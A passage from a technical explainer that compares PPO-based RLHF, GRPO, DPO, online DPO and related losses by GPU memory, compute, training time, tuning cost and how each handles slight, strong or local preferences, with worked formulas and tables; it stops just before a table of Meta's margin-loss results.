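GRPO saves memory but requires more generated text. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the noise in the group average shrinks only with the square root of the group size, and GRPO typically needs groups of 64 or more for stable training.

GRPO needs even less memory when a program can check the answers and supply the reward, because it then needs no reward model. This reduces the total for the 7-billion-parameter example to 126 GB, the same as ordinary DPO. Dropping the KL penalty as well removes the need for a reference model and reduces the total to 112 GB.

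Li and colleagues measured how much memory it takes to train a value model. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems using eight 80 GB A100s, with no reward model or reference model. One run trained the value model in the usual way, and the other used one they had trained earlier and frozen. Freezing it cut peak reserved memory per GPU from 32.4 GB to 23.0 GB.

Freezing saves 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 GB per GPU for a 4-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs. Li and colleagues attribute the other 2.4 GB to activations. However, the peak memory that actually held data fell by only 3.1 GB, from 22.0 GB to 18.9 GB, so the calculation may match the drop in reserved memory partly by chance.

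### Reward and value models of other sizes

The factor of two between PPO and DPO applies only when all the models are the same size. If the policy has $P$ parameters, the reward model $R$ and the value model $V$, their memory in bytes is

$$\text{DPO: } 18P, \qquad \text{PPO: } 18P + 2R + 16V.$$

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them and initialized the value models from it. For every policy, the reward model therefore took up 12 GB and the value model 96 GB, a total of 108 GB. The table compares this setup with the memory that DPO, which did not exist yet, would have needed for the same policies.

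| Policy | DPO | RLHF with 6-billion-parameter reward and value models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 23.4 GB | 131.4 GB | 5.6 |
| 6 billion | 108 GB | 216 GB | 2.0 |
| 175 billion | 3,150 GB | 3,258 GB | 1.03 |

For the largest InstructGPT model, RLHF needed only about 3% more memory than DPO would have. If the reference probabilities were stored in advance, DPO would need 2,800 GB, and RLHF would need 16% more than that. With reward and value models of 175 billion parameters, RLHF would have needed 6,300 GB. Ouyang and colleagues rejected reward and value models of that size partly because PPO would have needed much more compute and partly because training them was less stable.

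Some teams do the opposite and pair a small policy with larger reward and value models. *HybridFlow* (2024), which describes a system for running RLHF, gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward and value models of 70 billion parameters each. This needs 1,386 GB, 11 times as much as DPO. So a team short of memory can shrink the reward and value models before giving up on RLHF, as long as the smaller reward model still ranks responses accurately enough.

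### Adapters and shared weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces memory for both methods by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on called an adapter, so only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer state. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, and adds their product to the frozen matrix. Together, the thin matrices have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

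Adapters also let several models share weights. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so with LoRA the adapter is the only difference between them. Switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model, so the GPU needs only one copy of the weights. The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, so they can share weights in the same way.

In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) went further and put all four models on one set of weights. They first trained a single model with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the reward. During PPO, this model had one adapter for the policy and another for the value model. With both adapters off, it served as the reference and reward models.

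The table applies these options to the 7-billion-parameter example, assuming that each adapter has 70 million parameters and takes up 1.1 GB.

| Setup | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 252 GB | 126 GB |
| LoRA, with a separate copy of the weights for each model | 58.2 GB | 29.1 GB |
| LoRA, with adapters switched off to recover the frozen models | 30.2 GB | 15.1 GB |
| LoRA, with one copy of the weights for everything | 16.2 GB | 15.1 GB |

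In the last row, PPO needs only 7% more memory than DPO. Measurements by Santacroce and colleagues support the PPO figures. On 80 GB A100s, the models for LoRA-PPO on Llama 7B took up 53.2 GB per GPU with separate weights and 15.9 GB with one shared copy.

The researchers used the memory saved by sharing weights to train with larger batches. The separate models processed one example at a time per GPU and used 68.0 GB in total, including 12.5 GB of activations. With shared weights, each GPU processed four examples at a time and used 71.1 GB, of which 52.8 GB was activations.

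Sharing weights improved response quality for Llama 7B but reduced it for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Santacroce and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge each model's responses against those of the other versions. For Llama 7B, the shared model won 55.5% of the time on average, and the LoRA model with separate weights won 50.7%. For OPT-1.3B, the figures were 52.3% and 56.6%. The researchers suspect that a small model has less capacity to handle both language and rewards. Using a single adapter for both the policy and the value model saved little additional memory and gave much worse results on Llama 7B, with an average win rate of 46.5%.

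### The reference model in DPO

A standard DPO run keeps both the policy and a frozen copy of the reference model in memory throughout training, because the DPO loss compares the two models' probabilities. Zeng and colleagues write that DPO keeps only the policy in memory, but this is not true unless the team takes steps to avoid keeping the reference model there.

Zeng and colleagues also estimate memory use for Pythia-1B, a small open model, on Reddit summaries with a batch size of two on one device. They conclude that DPO needs less memory than RLHF, even counting the reference model. For models of 1 billion parameters each, the formulas give 36 GB for PPO, 18 GB for DPO and 16 GB for the policy alone, excluding activations. Both their figures and these are estimates, not measurements.

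There are three ways to make the statement true. One is LoRA, which recovers the reference model by switching off the adapter. Another is to compute the reference probabilities in advance:

1. Before training, the reference model processes every preferred and rejected response in the dataset.
2. The software saves one log-probability for each response and removes the reference model from memory.
3. During training, the software reads the saved numbers whenever the loss needs them.

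A dataset of 100,000 pairs needs 200,000 saved numbers, which take up less than 1 MB. TRL, a widely used training library, has a setting for saving them, and open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, works the same way.

People also often overstate how much memory this saves. Lambert says that storing the reference probabilities reduces peak memory by 50%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that it doubles the available GPU memory. The guide correctly estimates a saving of about 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, but full training of a policy that size takes 1,120 GB, so the total falls by only 11%, from 1,260 GB to 1,120 GB. The percentage is the same for any model size, since the reference model accounts for 2 of the 18 bytes per parameter, and it gets smaller once activations are included.

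Removing the separate reference model from memory does cut peak memory by almost half when the weights take up nearly all of it. In the 7-billion-parameter example with LoRA, the peak drops from 29.1 GB to 15.1 GB. The mistake may come from counting only the weights, which go from two copies to one.

As *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out, computing the probabilities in advance also fixes the reference model for the whole run. Updating the reference model partway through requires processing the dataset again. The responses have to stay the same too, so the method doesn't work for PPO, GRPO or online DPO, which generate new responses during training.

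The remaining option is a loss that has no reference model. In SimPO (simple preference optimization), which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, the reward for a response is its average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response should win. In the earlier DPO example, the polite response had a log-probability of −42 and the curt one −38. If they are 60 and 20 tokens long, their averages are −0.7 and −1.9. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the expression in brackets is 1.4 and the loss is 0.22.

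SimPO needs 112 GB in the 7-billion-parameter example, the same as DPO with stored reference probabilities. SimPO avoids computing those probabilities, but its loss omits the reference model that links DPO to the RLHF objective, which changes what the policy learns.

### Activations and the generation cache

DPO can need more activation memory than its model count suggests, because every training example contains two responses. *TeleBoost* (2026), which trains video generators, explains that standard DPO keeps the activations for both responses until it computes the gradient, so peak memory grows with their combined size. The paper proposes processing the responses one at a time. This works because the DPO gradient is the difference between the two responses' gradients, multiplied by a single number that depends on the margin. Once the software has computed that number, it can process one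 response, free the memory and process the other.

The output layer also uses a lot of memory. At each position, a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000, two responses of 1,000 tokens each require 256 million scores, which take up about 1 GB as 32-bit numbers.

In *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this memory DPO can do without. They trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on eight 32 GiB Ascend 910B chips, each processing two pairs at a time. Standard software computes output scores for the prompt and for padding (filler that makes texts in a batch equally long), although the loss uses only the scores for the responses. Skipping the unnecessary scores reduced peak memory per chip from 23,627 MB to 14,722 MB without changing the loss.

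That 38% reduction came entirely from the implementation. Another implementation choice, processing preferred and rejected responses together, was 5% faster than the software's original arrangement but used 27% more memory.

Activations and other overheads also take up considerable memory in full training. Gopalan and colleagues used DPO to train all 8.03 billion parameters of a model on eight GPUs. They kept the weights in 32-bit precision, so the trained model's state also came to 16 bytes per parameter, or 119.6 GiB in total. The software reserved about 196 GiB across the eight GPUs, of which the trained model's state made up about 61%.

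PPO, GRPO and online DPO also need a key–value cache, since the policy writes new responses during training. For each token, the cache stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values, in every layer of the model. A 7-billion-parameter model with the original Llama design has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so each token takes up

$$2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.5 \text{ MB}.$$

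If each prompt and its response total 1,000 tokens, writing 64 responses at once takes about 34 GB of cache. Many newer models have smaller caches because their attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3 8B needs a quarter as much for the same batch. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that writing fewer responses at a time reduces peak cache memory proportionally but makes generation less parallel. The software can also clear the cache before each update, so the cache and the activations don't have to be in memory at the same time.

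### Spreading the models across hardware

None of the full-training totals for the 7-billion-parameter example fits on one 80 GB GPU, so teams divide the models among several, which is called sharding. Santacroce and colleagues split only the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages across the GPUs and kept a full copy of everything else on each one. With eight GPUs, a trained model then takes 4 + 12/8 = 5.5 bytes per parameter on each GPU.

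For 7-billion-parameter models, PPO would need 105 GB per GPU and DPO 52.5 GB. Splitting everything equally among eight GPUs would reduce these requirements to 31.5 GB and 15.8 GB, so PPO would still need about twice as much memory as DPO. Santacroce and colleagues estimated that full PPO on Llama 7B needs 111.8 GB, plus 101.3 GB for activations. They scaled up measurements from a 1.3-billion-parameter model because the 7B run would not fit on their GPUs.

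Offloading moves data from the GPU to the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper but slower to reach. If the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages are offloaded, each trained model needs only 4 bytes per parameter on the GPU. The example then takes 84 GB for PPO and 42 GB for DPO. Storing the reference probabilities in advance would lower DPO's total to 28 GB, a saving of a third, compared with 11% without offloading.

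Frozen models are also easy to offload to main memory, because PPO uses them only to score finished responses. Offloading can make one method appear to need less memory than another when the difference lies in the software. *OR Else* (2026) reports that GRPO used less GPU memory than PPO during training. But the GRPO software offloaded the reward model between uses and limited responses to 64 tokens, while the PPO software kept the reward model on the GPU and allowed 128. The paper warns against treating the difference as an advantage of GRPO itself. Offloading did not reduce the brief peak of about 10 GB at the start, when the software loaded all the models together.

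RLHF can also run its models on separate machines, which lowers the memory needed on each machine but leaves some GPUs idle while others work. In one arrangement that *HybridFlow* describes, the policy and value model train at the same time on different GPUs, which are idle for a third of the time. Some systems keep a second copy of the policy to generate responses while the first copy trains. According to *HetRL* (2025), this increases memory use and makes the model less accurate, because it trains on responses from a slightly outdated policy. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the second copy's weights add 14 GB, as much as a frozen reward model of the same size.

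## Computation and training time

PPO needs nearly three times as many arithmetic operations as DPO to train on the same amount of text. The gap in running time is wider because PPO must first generate the text. In two comparisons by developers of open models, PPO used roughly 8 to 16 times as much machine time as DPO. The third claim is therefore right about computation, at least for DPO on stored pairs. Online DPO saves less because it also generates new responses.

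### Counting the operations

A language model processes text in a forward pass, which takes roughly 2 operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about 4 more operations per parameter for each token. These estimates exclude the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes substantial only in long texts.

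Suppose every model has $N$ parameters, and each prompt and its response together have $T$ tokens. Running a model on one response takes $2NT$ floating-point operations, and training on it takes $6NT$. For each pair, DPO trains the policy on two responses ($12NT$) and runs the reference model on both ($4NT$), for a total of $16NT$.

PPO does more work on each response:

1. The policy writes it, which costs $2NT$.
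2. The policy, reference model, reward model and value model each process the finished response, for $8NT$ in total. The policy's own pass records the old probabilities that PPO's clipping rule needs.
3. The policy and the value model both train on it, for $12NT$.

That comes to $22NT$ per response, or $44NT$ for two, which is 2.75 times the compute needed for a DPO pair. The table gives the corresponding counts for other methods.

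| Method | Writing | Processing without training | Training | Total for two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | $4NT$ | $12NT$ | $16NT$ |
| Online DPO with a reward model | $4NT$ | $8NT$ | $12NT$ | $24NT$ |
| RLOO or GRPO | $4NT$ | $12NT$ | $12NT$ | $28NT$ |
| PPO | $4NT$ | $16NT$ | $24NT$ | $44NT$ |

RLHF also has to train the reward model, which adds $12NT$ per labelled pair, once.

The ratio depends on how often each method reuses its data. PPO can make several update passes over the same responses, and each extra pass adds $24NT$ for two responses. With two passes the total is $68NT$, or 4.25 times a single pass of DPO, and with four it is $116NT$, or 7.25 times. DPO can also reuse its data, and three passes over a pair take $40NT$ if the team stores the reference probabilities, close to the $44NT$ for a single pass of PPO.

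Model size matters as much here as it did for memory. With $P$, $R$ and $V$ again standing for the sizes of the policy, reward model and value model, the operations per token are

$$\text{DPO: } 8P, \qquad \text{PPO with one update pass: } 12P + 2R + 8V.$$

PPO takes 1.5 times as much compute as DPO for the largest InstructGPT policy, which has 175 billion parameters and uses reward and value models of 6 billion each. This excludes the compute for the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into PPO training. PPO takes 14 times as much compute as DPO for a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward and value models of 70 billion each.

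### Why generation is slow

Writing a response takes the same number of operations as processing a finished one, but much more time. A model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. When it writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory again for every token.

The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB, and an 80 GB A100 can read about 2,000 GB per second from its memory. Generating each token of a single response requires reading all the weights, so the GPU can generate at most about 140 tokens per second and needs at least 7 seconds for 1,000 tokens. Processing 1,000 existing tokens takes the same 14 trillion operations as generating them, but an A100 at peak speed would finish in about 0.045 seconds.

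Generating many responses together is more efficient because the GPU can use each load of the weights for all of them. The A100 would have to generate roughly 150 responses at once before arithmetic, rather than memory speed, became the limit. With the original Llama design, the key–value cache alone for 150 responses of 1,000 tokens each would fill the GPU's memory.

Large batches also shrink as the shorter responses finish. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a million real conversations with language models, the median response was 378 tokens and one in twenty exceeded 1,373. In one of the paper's RLHF runs, a copy of the policy that was writing 24 responses produced 1,453 tokens per second, while another copy with one response left produced 103. Moving five responses from the first copy to the second raised their combined speed by 40%. The paper's system makes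 such moves automatically. It also uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them all in one pass.

### Where the time goes in RLHF systems

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed each stage of PPO in OpenRLHF, their open-source training system. The table shows the seconds taken to train Llama 2 models on 1,024 prompts with one update pass on A800 GPUs. "Scoring" covers the passes that process finished responses without training.

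| Policy | GPUs | Generation | Scoring | Training | Copying weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 263 | 33 | 171 | 4 | 471 |
| 13B | 32 | 372 | 30 | 197 | 10 | 609 |
| 34B | 32 | 721 | 326 | 444 | 35 | 1,526 |
| 70B | 32 | 2,253 | 323 | 1,801 | 112 | 4,489 |

Generation accounts for 2 of the 22 operations counted for PPO (9%) but took 47–61% of the time. Training accounts for 55% of the operations and took 29–40% of the time. The comparison is rough because the system ran different models on different GPUs, and some GPUs were idle during each stage.

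The last stage copies weights because training and generation work best with the model divided among GPUs in different ways. *HybridFlow* reports that a 70-billion-parameter policy requires transferring 140 GB of weights every round, which takes up to 36.4% of the round's time when training and generation run on separate hardware. DPO does not need this transfer.

In more recent measurements, generation also takes more than half of the total time. Wang and colleagues report over 68.4%. *ReDiPPO* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on maths. Generation took 56.1% of PPO's time for a model that answers directly and 62.2% for one that reasons at length first. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in a revised version of *OpenRLHF*, say the share often exceeds 90% when responses are thousands of tokens long. They also timed 7-billion-parameter models on eight H200 GPUs, with a program checking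 the answers instead of a reward model. Raising the maximum response length from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens increased the time per training step from 16 to 226 seconds.

A value model adds less training time than its share of operations suggests. In *ReDiPPO*, adding a value model to a method related to GRPO raised the average training time by 27% for the first model (from 1,451 to 1,840 seconds) and by 21% for the second. If the original method ran no reward or reference model, a value model of the same size as the policy would have raised the number of operations by 80%. Dropping the value model therefore saves a lot of memory but leaves most of the running time.

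PPO's speed depends heavily on the software used. On clusters of up to 128 A100s, *HybridFlow* ran PPO 3.67 times as fast on average as DeepSpeed-Chat, an older system, and 12.5 times as fast as NeMo-Aligner, which at that time generated text without a key–value cache. OpenRLHF's time for 1,024 prompts fell from 471 seconds to 237 between the two versions of its paper, apparently in the same 7-billion-parameter test, since both versions give 855.09 seconds for DeepSpeed-Chat. These differences are as large as the gap between PPO and DPO in the operation counts, so a comparison that used a slow PPO system is little use to a team with a fast one.

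### Total cost of PPO and DPO runs

The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) gives an early figure for the computation used in RLHF. Training its 175-billion-parameter model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, so PPO used about 12 times as much computation as fine-tuning but less than 2% as much as pretraining.

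Meta tried both PPO and DPO for Llama 3 and chose DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially in following instructions, but it gives no figures for the difference in compute.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of training its Tülu 3 models, reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two servers and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much server time. PPO generated 300,000 responses of up to 1,024 tokens and made one update pass over them. The 28 hours probably exclude training the reward model, and the project's final 8-billion-parameter reward model took 9 hours to train on eight H100s. PPO's average benchmark score was slightly below DPO's, but the developers hadn't tuned PPO much. They judged DPO the more economical choice for learning from preferences.

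*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives training times for 13-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback. PPO took three days on 256 of Google's TPUv3 chips, after roughly 10 hours of reward-model training. DPO took 9 hours on either 128 or 256 chips, but the paper doesn't specify which. Excluding reward-model training, PPO took 8 times as many chip-hours as DPO if DPO used 256 chips, or 16 times as many if it used 128.

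The difference in operation counts is much smaller. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts. If PPO generated one response to each and both methods went through the data once, PPO would need 1.4 times as many operations as DPO, or 2.1 times with the reward model included. Slow generation probably explains much of the remaining difference in training time. Both comparisons date from 2024, and faster generation software has probably since narrowed the gap.

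*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (January 2026), suggests a smaller gap. Its table of results for Llama-3-8B lists a "training cost" of 4–8 times that of supervised fine-tuning for PPO and 1.5 times for DPO. The survey doesn't define the term, describe a measurement or cite a source for the figures. They can't come from the papers that the table cites for PPO and DPO, which appeared in 2022 and 2023, before Llama 3 existed.

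The table's figures resemble operation counts. Supervised fine-tuning on one response takes $6NT$ operations. Per response, DPO takes 1.3 times as many, and PPO takes 3.7 times as many with one update pass and 7.7 times as many with three. The table may therefore be a reasonable guide to the number of operations, but it probably understates PPO's running time.

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest gap between PPO and DPO. To reach the same win rate in dialogue on eight A100s, PPO took 67 GPU-hours and DPO took 48. These hours are inconsistent with the paper's other figures. DPO needed 3.6 billion tokens of preference data to reach that win rate. By the counts above, training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens in 48 GPU-hours would require each A100 to run at nearly four times its peak speed. The Tülu 3 and UltraFeedback comparisons are better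 evidence.

### The running cost of online DPO

With two responses per prompt and a reward model as the judge, online DPO takes $24NT$ per pair, 1.5 times as much as standard DPO. Many teams generate more candidates than they train on. If they generate four responses per prompt and keep only the best and worst, generation and scoring take $16NT$ and the total rises to $32NT$, twice as much as standard DPO. The slowdown will usually be greater than these ratios, for the same reason as in PPO.

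Online DPO still needs less computation per response than PPO because it has no value model. A team can also generate responses in a few large rounds and run DPO after each one, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as iterative DPO. This requires fewer weight transfers between training and generation, but the responses become less on-policy towards the end of each round.

Another way to save time is to generate fewer responses. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DOTA, which chooses the questions to train on before the policy answers all of them. Earlier selection methods generated and scored responses to every question and then discarded most of the pairs, which reduced the computation needed for training but not for generation.

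DOTA aims to select the pairs that would change the policy most, which are those where the implicit reward doesn't yet clearly favour the preferred response. A large gap between a pair's reward-model scores doesn't reliably identify them, because the policy may already have learned the preference. Calculating a pair's effect exactly requires running both the policy and the reference model. Zhang and colleagues show that when online training keeps the two models close together, the reference model has a negligible effect on the result. DOTA can therefore estimate a pair's effect from the policy's log-probabilities in a single forward pass. It works in rounds and generates responses for only a small subset of the questions.

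The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B, with questions from UltraChat-200k and Anthropic's dialogue data. DOTA used about a third as much compute as full online DPO, and its models did about as well on 13 downstream tasks as models trained on responses to every question. This doesn't show that DOTA uses less compute than DPO on stored pairs.

Selecting data carefully doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for choosing which new pairs to label during online DPO, argues that random selection is often hard to improve on because modern models learn so much in pretraining and generate such varied candidates. A team that wants to cut the cost of online DPO should therefore try a random third of its questions before building a more complex selection system.

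In *Beyond Online Sampling*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues instead keep the stored pairs but paraphrase the old responses to resemble the current policy's writing. This removes the need for a reward model to judge new responses.

### Tuning and engineering

A team rarely gets good results from its first run, so the compute a method requires includes discarded runs. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured this for DPO by training Qwen3 models of five sizes on about 259,000 pairs with different learning rates and values of $\beta$. The table shows the compute used in H100 GPU-hours.

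| Model | Settings tried | All training runs | Average per run | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 234 | 23 | 410 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 315 | 32 | 356 |
| 4B | 18 | 1,787 | 99 | 723 |
| 8B | 15 | 1,578 | 105 | 500 |
| 14B | 17 | 2,809 | 165 | 614 |

Results depended heavily on the choice of settings. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best settings would beat the worst in about 85% of comparisons, and the worst left the model worse than it started. Settings also don't transfer reliably from a smaller model or a different dataset. On the combined benchmarks, the best settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion-parameter model. For both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, settings chosen on one preference dataset were the worst of the nine on another.

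The loss on held-out pairs predicted the best settings poorly, so a team also has to run benchmarks. But it can stop most runs early, because after about 30% of training the ranking of settings already resembled the final one, with a correlation of 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Running all 15 settings that far and finishing only the best three would take about 700 GPU-hours instead of 1,578.

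PPO also needs tuning, and each run takes longer. The Tülu 3 developers considered four values of $\beta$ and two learning-rate schedules. Trying all eight combinations would take about 450 server-hours at 56 per run, while eight DPO runs would take 32. If PPO takes 8 to 16 times as much compute as DPO, a single PPO run on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would take between about half as much compute as the 15-run DPO search and slightly more.

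Engineering effort is harder to measure. Hu and colleagues counted 8,523 lines of core code in OpenRLHF, 19,071 in TRL and 32,325 in verl, the open-source version of HybridFlow. Those totals cover several training methods, including DPO in OpenRLHF, so they don't isolate the extra work that PPO requires. The loss function in the original DPO paper takes about ten lines of Python, but the rest of the training code comes from an existing library.

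Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models described as aligned had received only supervised fine-tuning. DPO also took time, as developers needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Models such as Zephyr and Tülu 2 followed.

Cost is now less of a reason for large laboratories to avoid reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites an estimate that post-training, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026, used about 7.1 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and fewer than 4.1 million for pretraining. Much of this work trains models to complete tasks as agents, not to match human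 preferences, but it uses the same infrastructure for generating and scoring responses. A laboratory that already has this infrastructure can add PPO against a reward model with much less new engineering than a team without it, though it still pays for the extra GPU time.

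## How each method handles slight, strong and local preferences

RLHF has no built-in advantage over DPO in learning how strong a preference is. Ordinary labels leave that information out, and both methods can use it if annotators record it. DPO does have a problem with very similar responses, because training can make the preferred one less likely. RLHF is also easier to adapt to feedback on individual sentences. Whether the fourth claim, that RLHF captures subtle preferences better, is right therefore depends on what "subtle" or "fine-grained" means. People use these words for three things:

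- **A small gap** between two responses that are almost equally good, such as two polite drafts that differ in one phrase.
- **The strength of a preference.** A labeller may slightly prefer the polite draft to a plainer one, but strongly prefer it to the curt reply.
- **A local preference**, which concerns one part or one quality of a response. The student might like the apology but not the deadline that the model invented, or find the draft polite but too long.

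### Preference strength in ordinary labels

For one pair with margin $m$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. Every margin $m$ starts at 0, so every weight starts at one half, whether the labeller could barely choose between the two responses or the rejected one was dangerous. After that, the weights change only as the policy's margins change.

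Lambert lists this equal treatment among DPO's weaknesses and contrasts it with a reward model that can rate responses. But a reward model trained on the same labels also lacks information about how strong each preference is. Its loss has the weight $\sigma(-(r_w - r_l))$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the two responses, which is also close to one half until the scores separate. The reward model later gives graded scores, but it learns them from labels that only mark the preferred response.

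Under the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a preference is reflected only in how often labels agree. Suppose a dataset has 100 comparisons between a polite response and a curt one, and the polite one wins 95. If the model learns one margin $m$ for all of them, each of the 95 labels raises $m$ with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and each of the other five lowers it with weight $\sigma(m)$. These balance when $\sigma(m) = 0.95$, because 95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95. With 55 wins, they balance at $\sigma(m) = 0.55$. The table shows how far DPO must move the policy from the reference model to represent each level of agreement when $\beta = 0.1$.

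| Labels that agree | Reward gap | Change in log-odds between the responses | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 7 times |
| 75% | 1.10 | 11.0 | 59,000 times |
| 95% | 2.94 | 29.4 | 6 trillion times |

The best policy for RLHF requires the same changes, since it has the same formula.

Agreement among labellers is an imperfect measure of how strongly they hold a preference. Nearly everyone prefers an email without a typo, but few people care much about one typo. A reply on a divisive topic may split labellers evenly even though all of them feel strongly. The Bradley–Terry model gives the typo a larger reward gap than the divisive reply, whether it is used in RLHF or DPO.

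### Unanimous labels

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed agreement on each pair is 100%. The reward margin would have to be infinite to match that, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The pair's weight in the gradient shrinks to 0.007 at a margin of 5 but never reaches 0.

In DPO, $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy near the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one response always wins, the policy that minimizes the loss gives the other a probability of 0, however large $\beta$ is. A few extra labels don't reliably solve this, because when 80% of people prefer a response, three labels all favour it 51% of the time and five labels 33% of the time.

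The researchers demonstrated this with a policy that chose among just three responses. Each pair had one label, and the labels ranked the responses consistently. DPO moved all the probability to the top response at every strength of the KL penalty. Real language models are partly protected from this because they share parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the margins.

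The loss for reward models has the same flaw in theory. The proof that RLHF and DPO share an optimum excludes this case because it assumes that the reward-model loss has a minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is safer in practice because reward models underfit. Regularization and short training keep their scores finite, so the KL penalty works as intended. If the reward gap ends at 3, the optimal policy's log-odds change by 30 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by 3 when $\beta = 1$. Meta trained its *Llama 2* reward models for a single pass over the data because they could overfit with longer training.

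Stopping DPO early at a margin of 3 gives the same changes in log-odds, so DPO can get much of this protection too. But an RLHF team can set the reward gap first and then train the policy for as long as it likes under the KL penalty. According to Raheja and Pochhi, DPO's KL constraint holds only once training reaches the optimal solution.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, gives the margin a fixed target. Let $h$ be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Up to a constant factor, the loss for one pair is

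$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is 5, which is also the value of $h$ in the worked example of the polite and curt responses. IPO would keep $h$ at 5 for that pair and lower it if it rose to 8. At $h = 5$, DPO would still raise $h$, with a weight of 0.38.

IPO can still learn how strong a preference is from conflicting labels. If a share $p$ of the labels favours one response, the best value of $h$, the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 0.5 for 55% agreement and 4.5 for 95%, compared with 2.0 and 29.4 under DPO. However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits only this difference. Both responses can drift far from their original probabilities while $h$ stays at its target value.

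### Losses that use graded labels

A team that wants its model to learn preference strength can ask annotators for it. Meta did so for Llama 2, with the four grades described earlier, and turned each pair's grade into a margin term $g$ in the reward-model loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - g\big).$$

A larger $g$ means that the reward gap has to be wider before the loss becomes small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduces a scaled loss that puts the grade outside the logarithm:

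$$-g \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

With $g = 3$ for "much better" and $g = 1$ for "slightly better", this is like including each strong preference three times. The next table shows the weight on a pair when the reward gap is 0 and after it has grown to 3.

| Loss | Slightly better, gap 0 | Much better, gap 0 | Slightly better, gap 3 | Much better, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
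| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

When one response is strongly preferred, the margin loss keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores long after the standard loss has almost stopped doing so. The scaled loss makes larger updates for these pairs but doesn't set a target for the gap.

Meta tested the margin loss with two sets of margin values on its own helpfulness data. The figures are the percentage of held-out pairs that the reward model ordered correctly.

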